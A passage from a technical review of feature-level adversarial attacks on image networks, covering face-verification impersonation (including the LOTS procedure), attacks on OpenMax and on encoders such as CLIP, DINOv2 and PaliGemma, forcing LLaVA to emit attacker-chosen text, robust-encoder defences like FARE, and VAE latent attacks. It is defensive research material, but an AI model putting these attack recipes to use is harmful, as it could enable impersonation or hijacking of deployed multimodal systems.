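The displacement grows with depth. In *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019) classified each altered image by its nearest neighbour among real images at several layers of a VGG16 network. After a one-step label attack on MNIST digits, this gave the correct class for 69% of images at layer 4, 45% at layer 7, 26% at layer 10 and 23% at layer 13. For unaltered images, it was correct at least 95% of the time at each of these layers. Feature attacks on FC7 also preserved much of the source image in the early layers of CaffeNet.

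Later work on detecting adversarial images also treats them as outliers. One measure is local intrinsic dimensionality, the number of dimensions needed to describe the space around a point. If doubling the radius around a point quadruples the number of neighbours within it, the local dimensionality is 2, and if the number grows eightfold, it is 3. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) reports that earlier work on vision models found abnormally high values for adversarial images. *Protego* (2025) describes another detector, which estimates how densely real images fill the region around a representation in the last hidden layer.

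If feature attacks produce inliers, detectors that look for outliers may miss them. Someone who tests a detector only on label attacks could greatly overestimate how well it works. Sabour and colleagues did not try to detect their adversarial images, and they left open whether a classifier trained on many examples could learn to detect them.

### Which units are active

Two images can produce similar outputs through different sets of active units. Sabour and colleagues measured the overlap between these sets by dividing the number of units active for both the source and the altered image by the number active for at least one. If each image activates 100 units and they share 50, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or 33%.

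| Layer | Overlap with source, feature attack | Overlap with source, label attack |
|---|---|---|
| Conv 1 | 78% | 94% |
| Conv 3 | 60% | 85% |
| Conv 5 | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

Neither attack noticeably changed the number of active units at conv 5, so the overlaps there mean that about half of the source's active units stayed on after a feature attack and about four fifths after a label attack. The label attack mostly kept the source's paths through the network and changed the strength of the signals along them, while the feature attack closed many of those paths and opened others.

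The feature attack left very little of the source's pattern of active units at FC7, where the overlap was 12%. That could be close to chance, since two unrelated images that each activated a random fifth of the units would have an expected overlap of about 11%. The label attack changed the proportion of active units at FC7 by 13 percentage points, compared with 7 for the feature attack.

The contrast may be partly due to the size of the pixel changes. A feature attack can use its whole budget, while this label attack looks for the smallest change that works, and a larger change normally switches more units on and off. A fairer comparison would give both attacks the same budget.

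### Whether the network is too linear

The linearised attack, which optimises the image against a linear approximation of the network, was a test of whether Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of label attacks also covers feature attacks. Sabour and colleagues used the approximation

$$\phi_k(x) \approx \phi_k(x_s) + J_k(x_s)\,(x - x_s),$$

where $J_k(x_s)$ is the table of derivatives at the source. If the network were nearly linear across the whole budget, the resulting images should have fooled the real network as well. Because they stayed at 80% or more of the original distance from the target, Sabour and colleagues concluded that linearity may not explain feature attacks.

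Units that output zero at the source could account for much of this failure, because the approximation can never switch them on. Suppose that the source and target activate entirely different units and that both representations have length 1, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{2}$. Even with an unlimited budget, the approximation can at best switch off all the source's units, which leaves a distance of 1, or 71% of the original. Real pairs share some units, which lowers this minimum, but a limited budget leaves more of the distance in place, so a result of 80% or more isn't surprising.

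The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that a single linear approximation holds across the whole budget. A weaker version of the explanation could still be true, in which small changes add up within each linear piece of the network and the search recalculates the gradient whenever it moves to a new piece.

Results on a newer network fit this weaker version. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, studied the image encoder of ImageBind, which converts 150,528 pixel values into a representation of 1,024 numbers. They found that a linear model predicted well how fast the representation changes close to an image. The representation changed about 100 times as fast in the directions that the attack followed as in random directions. Because the encoder has 149,504 more inputs than outputs, there must also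 be at least that many independent directions in which a very small change has no effect to first order. But Salman and colleagues didn't repeat the linearised attack, and their own search took thousands of steps. Their findings concern the area close to an image and don't contradict the 2015 result.

### Networks with random weights

If feature attacks exploit something that a network learns, an untrained network should resist them. Sabour and colleagues attacked two untrained versions of CaffeNet. One had ordinary random weights, drawn from the distribution used to start CaffeNet's training. The other had orthonormal random weights, made by adjusting the ordinary ones so that the weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The table gives the average ratio of remaining to original distance, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

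| Layer | Budget | Trained | Orthonormal random | Ordinary random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv 2 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Conv 2 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Conv 2 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Norm 2 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Norm 2 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Norm 2 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| FC7 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| FC7 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| FC7 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

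At FC7, the network with orthonormal weights was as easy to attack as the trained one. Ordinary random weights made the attack harder at small budgets but not at large ones. Training made Conv 2 easier to attack. The gap between trained and orthonormal weights at that layer was 10 to 14 percentage points, somewhat more than the 10% Sabour and colleagues mention in their text.

So a network's architecture alone can leave it open to this attack, even if the network has learned nothing from photographs. Sabour and colleagues more cautiously suggest that the network's structure may be one significant factor.

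Trained and untrained networks may fail for different reasons. An untrained network has no learned classes, so the altered image can't join a meaningful neighbourhood of dogs or cars, and the researchers report only distance ratios for these networks. Training might also be able to prevent the attack. CaffeNet's ordinary training never penalised the network for reacting strongly to invisible changes, so the experiment didn't test whether such a penalty would help.

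### Training against small changes

Adversarial training adds such a penalty. At each step it searches for the small change that most increases the loss on each training image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. With weights $\theta$, label $y$ and a training budget $\epsilon$, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert r\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \text{loss}_\theta(x + r,\, y)\Big].$$

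The formula includes only labels, but the training also changes the representations. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared ResNet-50 classifiers trained in this way with ordinary ones. They ran a feature attack on the layer just before the class scores, at first with no limit on the change to the image. The resulting image often still looked like the source when they attacked the ordinary network, but it came to look like the target when they attacked the adversarially trained one, whichever source image the search started from.

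They then limited the L2 size of the change. In the ordinary network, the search could still match the target's representation while staying near the source, but in the adversarially trained network it could not come close to matching it until the limit was far larger than the one used in training. Even under tight limits, recognisable features of the target began to appear in the image.

A stuck optimiser is a less convincing explanation than usual for this failed search, because the same search succeeded in the adversarially trained network once it was allowed to change the image enough, and it then produced pictures that resemble the target. These pictures are also better evidence than the inversions in the 2015 experiments, whose method favoured natural-looking images. Engstrom and colleagues added no such preference, so the resemblance has to come from the network. It appeared even when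 the search started from noise, or when the target belonged to a class absent from the training data.

This suggests that feature attacks work because ordinary training lets a network use any pattern that helps it predict labels, including patterns that people can't see. An attacker can then add the invisible patterns of a dog to a picture of a car. Adversarial training makes these patterns much less useful to the network, so an attacker who wants to imitate a dog has to draw something that looks like one. The random-weight results complicate this explanation, since an untrained network hasn't learned any predictive patterns. It seems more likely that these architectures are sensitive to invisible changes by default, and that ordinary training does little to reduce that sensitivity.

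In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) ran a related test on encoders that learn to match images with text, such as CLIP. They altered images so that their representations moved towards that of a text naming a target class, then checked whether a separately trained ResNet-50 classifier also detected the class. With a very large perturbation budget of 64 out of 255, the target was among the classifier's top five answers for 1% of the images made using ordinary CLIP, and for 19% and 29% of those made using two adversarially trained versions. Yet ordinary CLIP gave the highest similarity score between its altered images and the target text.

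At a budget of 4 out of 255, the independent classifier detected almost no sign of the target in images made on any of the encoders. Even at 64, no encoder's images reached Yang and Zhou's reference score, the average for half-and-half blends of the source and a real picture of the target class, though the best came close. Yang and Zhou compared published models that differ in more than adversarial training, so the differences in their results can't be attributed to that training alone.

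*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) approaches the same problem by measuring how many dimensions the images that CLIP assigns to a concept span. For small pictures with 3,072 pixel values, natural images of cats spanned about 10 dimensions by one measure, while the images that CLIP counts as cats spanned 2,650. In a larger version of the experiment, the images assigned to a meaningless string of letters spanned about as many dimensions as those assigned to a real concept. A set that extends in nearly every direction is likely to pass close to any given photograph, which would help an attacker, but a set can have many dimensions and still lie far from the photograph.

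### Vision transformers and self-supervised encoders

CaffeNet and the other networks of 2015 are convolutional, but many newer encoders are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer. Salman and colleagues matched the representations of unrelated photographs in ImageBind with changes that they describe as unnoticeable. They also report success on DeiT and Swin, and on BEiT, ViTMAE and ViTMSN, which come from self-supervised training without human labels. Most of this evidence consists of illustrated examples, so it shows that the attack works on these networks but not how often, or how the networks compare.

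Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, attacked a transformer that grades photographs of the retina. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two representations, which is 1 when they point the same way. On two datasets, the altered images had average similarities of 0.84 and 0.77 to their targets and 0.34 and 0.37 to their own originals. The attack moved the representations towards the targets, but on average did not make them nearly identical.

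The altered images received the target's true label in 73% to 76% of cases, well below the 95% that Sabour and colleagues found for CaffeNet. Much of the gap may come from the classifier, which correctly labeled only 81% of ordinary images on one dataset, so even a perfect imitation of the target would often receive the wrong label. Sabour and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing targets that the network already classified correctly. Raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.10 barely changed the rate, which suggests that the limit on the size of the change did not cause the lower rate.

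Self-supervised training doesn't appear to be a defence on its own. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that DINO, a widely used self-supervised method, made classifiers no more secure against adversarial images than ordinary training with labels did. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) attacks pre-trained encoders with almost the same objective as the 2015 attack, but adds the requirement that the distance to the target's representation fall below a fixed threshold for the attack to count as a success.

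These later experiments retest two of the 2015 conclusions. A small change can still make one image imitate another's internal representation in a modern encoder, and the network still usually assigns it the other image's label. Engstrom and colleagues report an important exception for adversarially trained networks. Sabour and colleagues' evidence on neighbourhoods, active units, linearity and random weights comes from networks designed between 2012 and 2015, mainly CaffeNet. Determining whether an outlier-based detector would protect a current transformer would require repeating the neighbourhood tests on that model.

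## Testing systems that read features rather than labels

Many systems use a network's representations and ignore its class scores. A face-verification system has to recognise people who were not in the training data, so its developers remove the layer that produces class scores. The system accepts two photographs as showing the same person if their representations are similar enough. Image search ranks pictures by how similar their representations are to the query's. An open-set recogniser compares an image's representation with those of known classes and can reject the image as unfamiliar. Many multimodal language models receive pictures as representations produced by an image encoder.

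### Why a flipped label is the wrong test

A label attack only has to make a wrong class score highest. Suppose person A's representation points along (1, 0), person B's points along (0, 1), and a classifier names whichever person is closer in angle. Turning A's representation 46 degrees toward B changes the label to B. But its cosine similarity to B is then only 0.72, so a verification system with a threshold of 0.85 would still reject A as B. Impersonation would require a turn of more than 58 degrees. A tester who used only the label attack could wrongly conclude that the system resists impersonation, because the attack stopped before reaching that angle.

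Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, compared feature attacks with label attacks on a face recognition network, using photographs of 500 people. For the feature attack, they used Sabour and colleagues' procedure and stopped once a nearest-neighbour search identified the altered face as someone else. For the label attack, they added a classification layer and used the Carlini–Wagner method, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. They then tested both sets of images on verification, with a cosine-similarity threshold of 0.448.

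With a budget of 5 out of 255, the targeted feature attack raised the share of pairs of different people accepted as the same person from 4.0% to 92.8%. For the targeted label attack, the share fell from 50.5% to 34.9%. This fall deserves little weight because the starting value is hard to explain, as a working threshold should reject nearly all such pairs. The untargeted attacks give a clearer comparison. The feature attack raised the share of accepted pairs from 19.9% to 81.5%, and the label attack raised it from 8.0% to 9.3%.

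The feature attack's advantage over the label attack was much smaller when the aim was to avoid recognition. With the same budget of 5, the targeted feature attack raised the share of same-person pairs that were rejected from 5.4% to 18.9%, and the label attack raised it from 4.0% to 17.1%. The gap was probably small because the search stopped as soon as the face resembled someone else, without moving it further from its owner. To test evasion, an attack should instead maximise the distance from the owner's representation.

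Massoli and colleagues also trained detectors on label attacks, using the distances between an image's representations and the centres of the known classes at 16 depths in the network. On targeted feature attacks, the best detector scored 0.98, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. So an altered image that looks typical at the attacked layer can still be detected at other layers, perhaps the earlier ones, where it still resembles its source. On untargeted feature attacks, the best score was only 0.70. The experiments did not include an attack that was also optimised to evade the detector.

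### LOTS and face recognition

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, designed a cheaper feature attack for systems of this kind. LOTS stands for layerwise origin-target synthesis. Its target $t$ can be any vector, including the average representation of several photographs of a person, which is what many face-recognition systems store. The attack uses the gradient of a Euclidean loss,

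$$\eta = \nabla_x\, \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert t - f(x)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $f(x)$ is the representation at the chosen layer. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute $\eta$ for the current image and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Subtract the result from the image and clip every value to the range 0 to 255. The most affected colour value moves by one step, and the others move by less.
3. Round a copy of the image to whole numbers and test that copy on the system.
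4. Stop if the system accepts the copy as the target. Otherwise continue from the unrounded image.

The search continues from the unrounded image because many values change by less than half a rounding step per iteration, and rounding would erase those changes. A search that has not succeeded after 500 iterations counts as a failure.

The acceptance threshold gives LOTS a clear criterion for success, which a plain feature attack lacks. But LOTS has no perturbation budget, so the tester has to measure afterwards how much the image changed. Rozsa and colleagues did this by aligning the original and altered images and scoring the similarity of their local structure, with 1 meaning no difference.

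They tested three systems built on VGG Face, a network trained to name 2,622 people. One was the original classifier, and the other two compared a face's representation with each person's stored average, using either Euclidean or cosine distance. The distance thresholds were set so that one ordinary impostor in 1,000 would be wrongly accepted. The attack altered one photograph of each of twelve people to impersonate everyone in the dataset. It succeeded for every target on both distance-based systems. On the classifier, it succeeded for about 98.3% of targets, whether it aimed at the stored averages or at the class outputs. The changes were slightly less visible on the distance-based systems than on the classifier, and least visible with cosine distance, even though that system was more accurate than the Euclidean one on ordinary faces.

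Rozsa and colleagues conclude that systems using deep features are easier to attack than the full classifier. The difference in success rates is weak evidence. Each of the twelve failed on 41 to 45 targets, mostly the same people, whom the researchers suspect the classifier has trouble recognising at all. The difference in visibility is stronger evidence, but it depends on the threshold, since a stricter one would make the search run longer. The experiments do show that removing the classification layer offers no protection. Six of the twelve were not in the training data, and as a group they did no worse than the six who were.

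### Why OpenMax failed to reject the altered images

OpenMax replaces a classifier's final step with one that can label an image "unknown". It stores each class's average activation vector at the penultimate layer, computed from correctly classified training images. It then uses the distance between a new image's activation vector and these averages to estimate the probability that the image belongs to no known class. Bendale and Boult, who designed OpenMax, had reported that it corrected or detected many adversarial images.

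In *Adversarial Robustness*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) attacked OpenMax on GoogLeNet with a version of LOTS that works on the penultimate layer. They started from eight photographs, two patterned images that people can't recognise and two images of random noise, and tried to get each classified as every other ImageNet class. As targets, they used both an artificial vector, with 100 for the desired class and −100 for every other class, and the class average that OpenMax stores.

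With the artificial vectors, the attack reached between 64.5% and 91.0% of the classes on OpenMax, depending on the starting image, and at least 99% on the ordinary classifier. With the stored averages, it reached between 94.7% and 100% on OpenMax, almost the same as on the ordinary classifier. OpenMax assigned even the random noise, which it had originally labelled unknown, to a chosen known class in about 95% of attempts.

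OpenMax fails because it measures familiarity with the same quantity that the attack changes. Moving an image's activations towards the artificial vector can raise the desired class's score while making the image look less familiar, because that vector is far from anything a real image produces. Moving them towards the class's stored average raises both the score and the apparent familiarity. The attacker may not need the stored averages, since Rozsa and colleagues expect that averaging the activations of several ordinary pictures of the class would work about as well.

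In the altered images, the desired class often won only narrowly. OpenMax recognised a stingray with 92.2% confidence, then classified the altered image as a goldfish with 28.9%. Requiring a minimum confidence might block some of these attacks, but the search stopped as soon as the desired class came first, so a longer search might have raised the goldfish figure. A strict minimum would also reject some genuine images, because OpenMax gave an ordinary photograph of a bee only 15.5%.

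### Destroying the features without a target

Many tests don't need a target image, because the tester only wants to know how much damage a small change can do. The Feature Disruptive Attack, which Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu introduced in *FDA*, tries to reverse the pattern of strong and weak activations throughout the network. At each position in a layer it computes the average activation across the channels for the clean image. Let $H$ be the activations that were above this average and $W$ those that were below it. The attack maximises

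$$\sum_{\text{layers}} \Big(\log \lVert W(x')\rVert_2 - \log \lVert H(x')\rVert_2\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty < \epsilon,$$

where $x'$ is the altered image. If a layer had one position with activations (4, 3, 1, 0), the average would be 2, the strong pair would have norm 5 and the weak pair norm 1, so the layer would contribute $\log(1/5) = -1.6$. Changing the activations to (1, 0, 4, 3) would raise this to +1.6.

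The clearest evidence comes from Show-and-Tell, a captioning system whose developers further trained a public Inception-V3 classifier. Ganeshan and colleagues used only the public classifier to compute the altered images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. On CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people, Show-and-Tell scored 103.2 on clean images, 47 to 49 after three label attacks and 4.9 after the feature attack. Its captions for white noise scored 2.8, so the captions produced after the feature attack had almost no connection with the pictures.

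Counting flipped labels would not have revealed this difference, because on VGG-16 the feature attack changed 97.8% of labels and the best label attack changed 99.9%. Measuring the average cosine distance from the clean image would not have revealed it either. At the last hidden layer of Inception-V3, that distance was 0.55 after the feature attack and 0.51 after an ordinary label attack. The direction of the change evidently matters as well as its size, so a tester should also run the tasks that depend on the features.

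The attack also works on networks that have no labels. It disrupted a network that redraws photographs in an artistic style, although the only evidence is example pictures.

### Attacks on DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP

One public encoder now often serves many different systems. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* measures what happens to several of them when an attack alters the encoder's output. It minimises the cosine similarity between the altered and original representations after subtracting the average representation $\mu$ of a set of images:

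$$\min_{x'} \; \cos\big(f(x') - \mu,\; f(x) - \mu\big).$$

The subtraction removes what all images have in common. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions after subtracting their shared component, (10, 0).

The attack took 50 steps, with changes limited to 8 out of 255, and the comparisons used a typical (root-mean-square) change of about 2.6 out of 255. The table gives results for the small version of DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer that produces one vector for each patch of the image and another, the class token, for the whole image. The segmentation score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones.

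| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| On the patch vectors | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| On the class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| On the classification output | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| On the segmentation output | 40.6 | 9.2 |

The attack on the patch vectors damaged each task almost as much as the attack designed for that task. The classification attack also severely damaged segmentation, so a label attack is not always a poor test of the features, but its effects may not carry over to other tasks. Heavy JPEG compression, by comparison, lowered classification accuracy by only half a point.

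On an image-search benchmark, the same model's average precision fell from 82.1 to 0.6 on the easy queries. CLIP's accuracy at classifying images from class names alone fell from 56% to 0.03%. The attack also worked on PaliGemma, a multimodal model, through its SigLIP image encoder, without using the language model. PaliGemma's CIDEr score for captions fell from 131.4 to 16.4. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell only from 95.9% to 76.0%, but guessing gets many of those right, so they are a poor measure of how much visual information survives.

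Altered images computed on a public encoder sometimes fail against a version that has been trained further. DINOv2 still classified 92.4% of them correctly after full fine-tuning on ImageNet, but only 10.4% after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. Show-and-Tell also remained vulnerable after long further training, and *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) reports that attacks on public encoders can survive tuning for a specific task. We therefore can't assume that other models would reach 92.4%, and that figure doesn't measure resistance to an attack computed on the fine-tuned weights themselves.

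### Making the encoder itself more robust

Adversarial training can reduce this weakness, but an encoder inside a larger system has to keep producing representations that the rest of the system can use. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, addressed both needs with a method called FARE. They start from a copy of CLIP's image encoder and adjust it to minimise

$$\max_{\lVert z - x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\rVert_2^2,$$

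where $\phi$ is the new encoder and $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original. The inner maximisation is an untargeted feature attack. If its true maximum for an image were 0.01, every altered version within the budget would have a representation within 0.1 of the original. This includes the unaltered image, since $z = x$ is one of the options. In practice a ten-step search only estimates the maximum, so training gives no guarantee.

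FARE needs no labels or text. An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to classify adversarial images correctly using the text representations of ImageNet's class names. This training can distort the representations of other concepts. It constrains only the direction of each representation, although many multimodal models also use its length.

The table shows average accuracy on 13 datasets that neither method used for fine-tuning.

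| Encoder | Unaltered images | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE and TeCoA both greatly improve on the original CLIP. FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is that it is about 7 points more accurate on unaltered images, while results under attack are mixed. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% as much computation as training CLIP.

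Schlarmann and colleagues then put the new encoder into LLaVA, a multimodal model, without retraining anything else. They made 150 attempts, of 10,000 iterations each, to force the model to output an exact text chosen by the attacker. Every attempt succeeded with the original encoder, and none succeeded with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. They note that 500 iterations would have made the attack look much weaker. An untargeted attack with a budget of 4/255 still lowered the CIDEr score of the new encoder's captions from 102.4 to 40.9, compared with a fall from 115.5 to 3.1 for the original. The new encoder also reduced harmful responses triggered by altered images, but Schlarmann and colleagues call that test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

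*Dithering Defense* (2026) argues that adversarial training can't be applied to PaliGemma's frozen encoder without retraining the whole model. The LLaVA results are evidence against this as a general rule, because FARE is designed to produce a robust encoder that can replace the original without such retraining. However, they don't show how well this would work for PaliGemma.

FARE needs no text, so it also works on DINO and DINOv2. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that robust versions of CLIP and DINO were better at predicting which of two pictures people would judge more similar to a third, with gains of 3–7% even on unaltered images. For similarity search, then, robustness may not reduce accuracy as it usually does.

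*Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds secret vectors to the transformer's input without changing the encoder's weights. This greatly improved DINOv2's results under attack, but the attacks did not use the secret vectors, so the gain depends on keeping them secret. A white-box test would have to include the vectors when computing the gradient.

Later methods outperform FARE on some measures. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports average accuracy under attack 16–17% above FARE's across 16 datasets, although FARE had the highest accuracy on clean images. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines FARE with TeCoA. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), large encoders trained adversarially from the start did better under attack than FARE in several tests. Training such an encoder takes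 far more computation than fine-tuning an existing one, and a multimodal model built around a different encoder would need further training to use the new representations.

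## Choosing what to attack in a variational autoencoder

An autoencoder's decoder depends on the latent code, so an attack can target the code itself, the reconstruction, or a classifier that reads the code. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) compared these three options and described a setting in which someone might use them.

### Sending one image and receiving another

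Kos and colleagues imagine two people who exchange pictures over a network. To save bandwidth, they share a VAE, so the sender transmits only each picture's latent code and the receiver decodes it. An attacker has a copy of the VAE but can't change the bytes in transit, so he alters a picture of a kitten and puts it on a web page. The sender sees an ordinary kitten and sends its code, but the receiver decodes it into something else, such as a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

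The sender and the receiver may also be the same person, who stores compressed images and opens them later. In another version, a surveillance system compresses its video before other software analyses it, so the software analyses whatever the attacker wanted the video to show. *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) gives the example of a contract that turns into a different contract in transmission.

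The attack works only if the VAE can produce the attacker's chosen image. Kos and colleagues assume that the VAE normally reconstructs images of the target class well. A VAE trained only on pictures of kittens would probably fail to produce a legible payment request, so the example requires a model trained on much more varied images than the digits and faces in their experiments.

In 2017, Kos and colleagues could cite only research proposals for compression of this kind. *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (2024) describes JPEG AI as the first complete image compression standard based on neural networks, and tests six attacks on ten learned compression models, including JPEG AI. *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression* (2021) had already shown that a targeted attack could make learned codecs decode an altered image into a close match for another image's reconstruction. *Bitstream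 Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) develops white-box attacks that try to make two different images compress to the same bits.

### Three losses and their costs

Write $E(x)$ for the code that the encoder assigns to an image and $D(z)$ for the image that the decoder makes from a code. All three attacks solve

$$\min_{x_{\text{adv}}} \; \lambda\,\lVert x_{\text{adv}} - x_s\rVert_2 + \text{loss}(x_{\text{adv}}),$$

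where $x_s$ is the source image and $\lambda$ sets the price of changing it. They differ in the loss:

- The classifier attack first trains a small classifier $h$ to predict labels from latent codes, with the VAE's weights frozen. Its loss is the classification loss of $h(E(x_{\text{adv}}))$ for the label that the attacker wants. It requires labelled images of the target class and of at least one other class.
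- The output attack compares reconstructions. Its loss is $H\big(D(E(x_t)),\, D(E(x_{\text{adv}}))\big) + \text{KL}\big(q(z|x_{\text{adv}})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$, where $x_t$ is the target image and $H$ is the cross-entropy, a pixel-by-pixel reconstruction error. This is the VAE's own training loss, with the target's reconstruction as the image to reproduce.
- The latent attack uses the distance between codes, $\lVert E(x_t) - E(x_{\text{adv}})\rVert_2$. It is the feature attack of Sabour and colleagues with the latent code as the chosen layer.

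At each step, the latent attack runs only the encoder. The classifier attack also runs a small network, and the output attack runs the encoder and the whole decoder. The table shows how long Kos and colleagues took to make 1,000 altered images and the average L2 size of the change.

| Attack | Networks run at each step | MNIST, seconds | MNIST, L2 change | SVHN, seconds | SVHN, L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
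| Latent | Encoder | 236 | 2.96 | 242 | 2.80 |
| Classifier | Encoder and classifier | 277 | 3.36 | 274 | 1.77 |
| Output | Encoder and decoder | 734 | 3.68 | 895 | 2.36 |

The output attack took about three times as long as the latent attack on MNIST and almost four times as long on SVHN, a set of small colour photographs of house numbers. The output attack still took less than a second per image, so running time is no reason to leave it out when testing models of this size. The difference matters more for a model with a large decoder, or for a test that repeats every attack at many settings of $\lambda$.

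A single-step attack takes less computation but was ineffective when Kos and colleagues tested it. They applied the fast gradient sign method to the VAE loss and inspected 100 reconstructed digits. None changed class on an ordinary VAE, and only two did on the other model they tested.

### Comparing distributions of codes

Kos and colleagues used only the mean of the encoder's distribution of codes. Tabacof and colleagues compared the whole distributions:

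$$\min_{d} \; \text{KL}\big(q(z|x_s + d)\,\|\,q(z|x_t)\big) + C\,\lVert d\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad L \le x_s + d \le U,$$

where $d$ is the change to the source image, $L$ and $U$ are the smallest and largest valid pixel values, and $C$ plays the same role as $\lambda$. For ordinary autoencoders, they found that the plain L2 distance between codes was enough. For VAEs, the KL divergence worked better.

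The order of the two distributions matters. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) puts the altered image's distribution first and the target's second, as do Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*. When both distributions are normal and treat the coordinates as independent, the divergence has an exact formula. With subscript $a$ for the altered image and $t$ for the target, it is

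$$\sum_j \left[\log\frac{\sigma_{t,j}}{\sigma_{a,j}} + \frac{\sigma_{a,j}^2 + (\mu_{a,j} - \mu_{t,j})^2}{2\,\sigma_{t,j}^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right].$$

The optimiser needs no random samples to evaluate this sum, because the encoder outputs every quantity in it.

Suppose that the code has one coordinate and that the two means are 1 apart. The divergence then depends heavily on the standard deviations:

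| Standard deviation, altered image | Standard deviation, target | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 60.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.1 |

Two clouds whose centres are 1 apart hardly overlap if each has width 0.1, but overlap considerably if each has width 0.5. The last two rows compare the same two distributions in opposite order. The divergence is large when the altered image's cloud is wide and the target's is narrow, because most codes drawn from the wide cloud are very unlikely under the narrow one.

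These numbers affect the search through its gradient. The derivative of the divergence with respect to the altered image's mean is $(\mu_a - \mu_t)/\sigma_t^2$, so the same error in the mean produces a gradient 25 times as large when the target's standard deviation is 0.1 as when it is 0.5. The attack therefore concentrates on coordinates that the encoder specifies precisely for the target, and the decoder probably relies on these more than on the others. The L2 distance weights all coordinates equally, which may be why it worked less well on VAEs.

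The order of the arguments also determines whether the search can lower its loss without approaching the target. If the altered image's distribution comes first, the best standard deviation for it is always the target's, however far apart the means are. If the target's distribution comes first, the search can lower the loss by widening the altered image's distribution. For example, if both standard deviations start at 0.1 and the means stay 1 apart, raising the altered image's standard deviation to about 1 lowers the divergence from 50 to 2.3. The mean code has not moved, so it still decodes to the same picture. A tester who writes this loss by hand should check the order of the arguments, since a falling loss could otherwise be mistaken for progress towards the target.

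The scale of the divergence also changes the effect of a given $C$. Suppose that $C$ is 10, that moving the mean the full distance of 1 requires a change of norm 3 to the image, and that the required change is proportional to the distance moved. Let $m$ be the fraction of the distance that the attack covers. If both standard deviations are 0.1, the attack minimises $50(1-m)^2 + 30m$ and covers 70% of the distance. If both are 0.5, it minimises $2(1-m)^2 + 30m$ and leaves the image unchanged. The encoder's mean is equally easy to move in both cases, but a test at only this value of $C$ would make the second model look immune. Tabacof and colleagues varied $C$ from about one millionth to about one million, which is wide enough to cover large differences in scale.

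Willetts and colleagues treat the measure of distance as another choice for the tester. They ran the KL attack, an output attack and a new latent attack on the same models. The new attack uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which for these distributions is the square root of

$$\sum_j \left[(\mu_{a,j} - \mu_{t,j})^2 + (\sigma_{a,j} - \sigma_{t,j})^2\right].$$

For the four rows of the table above, this sum is 1, 1, 1.16 and 1.16. It doesn't depend on the order of the distributions, and an error in the mean adds the same amount whatever the target's standard deviation. This makes a fixed penalty easier to compare across models, but the sum doesn't emphasize precise coordinates as the KL divergence does.

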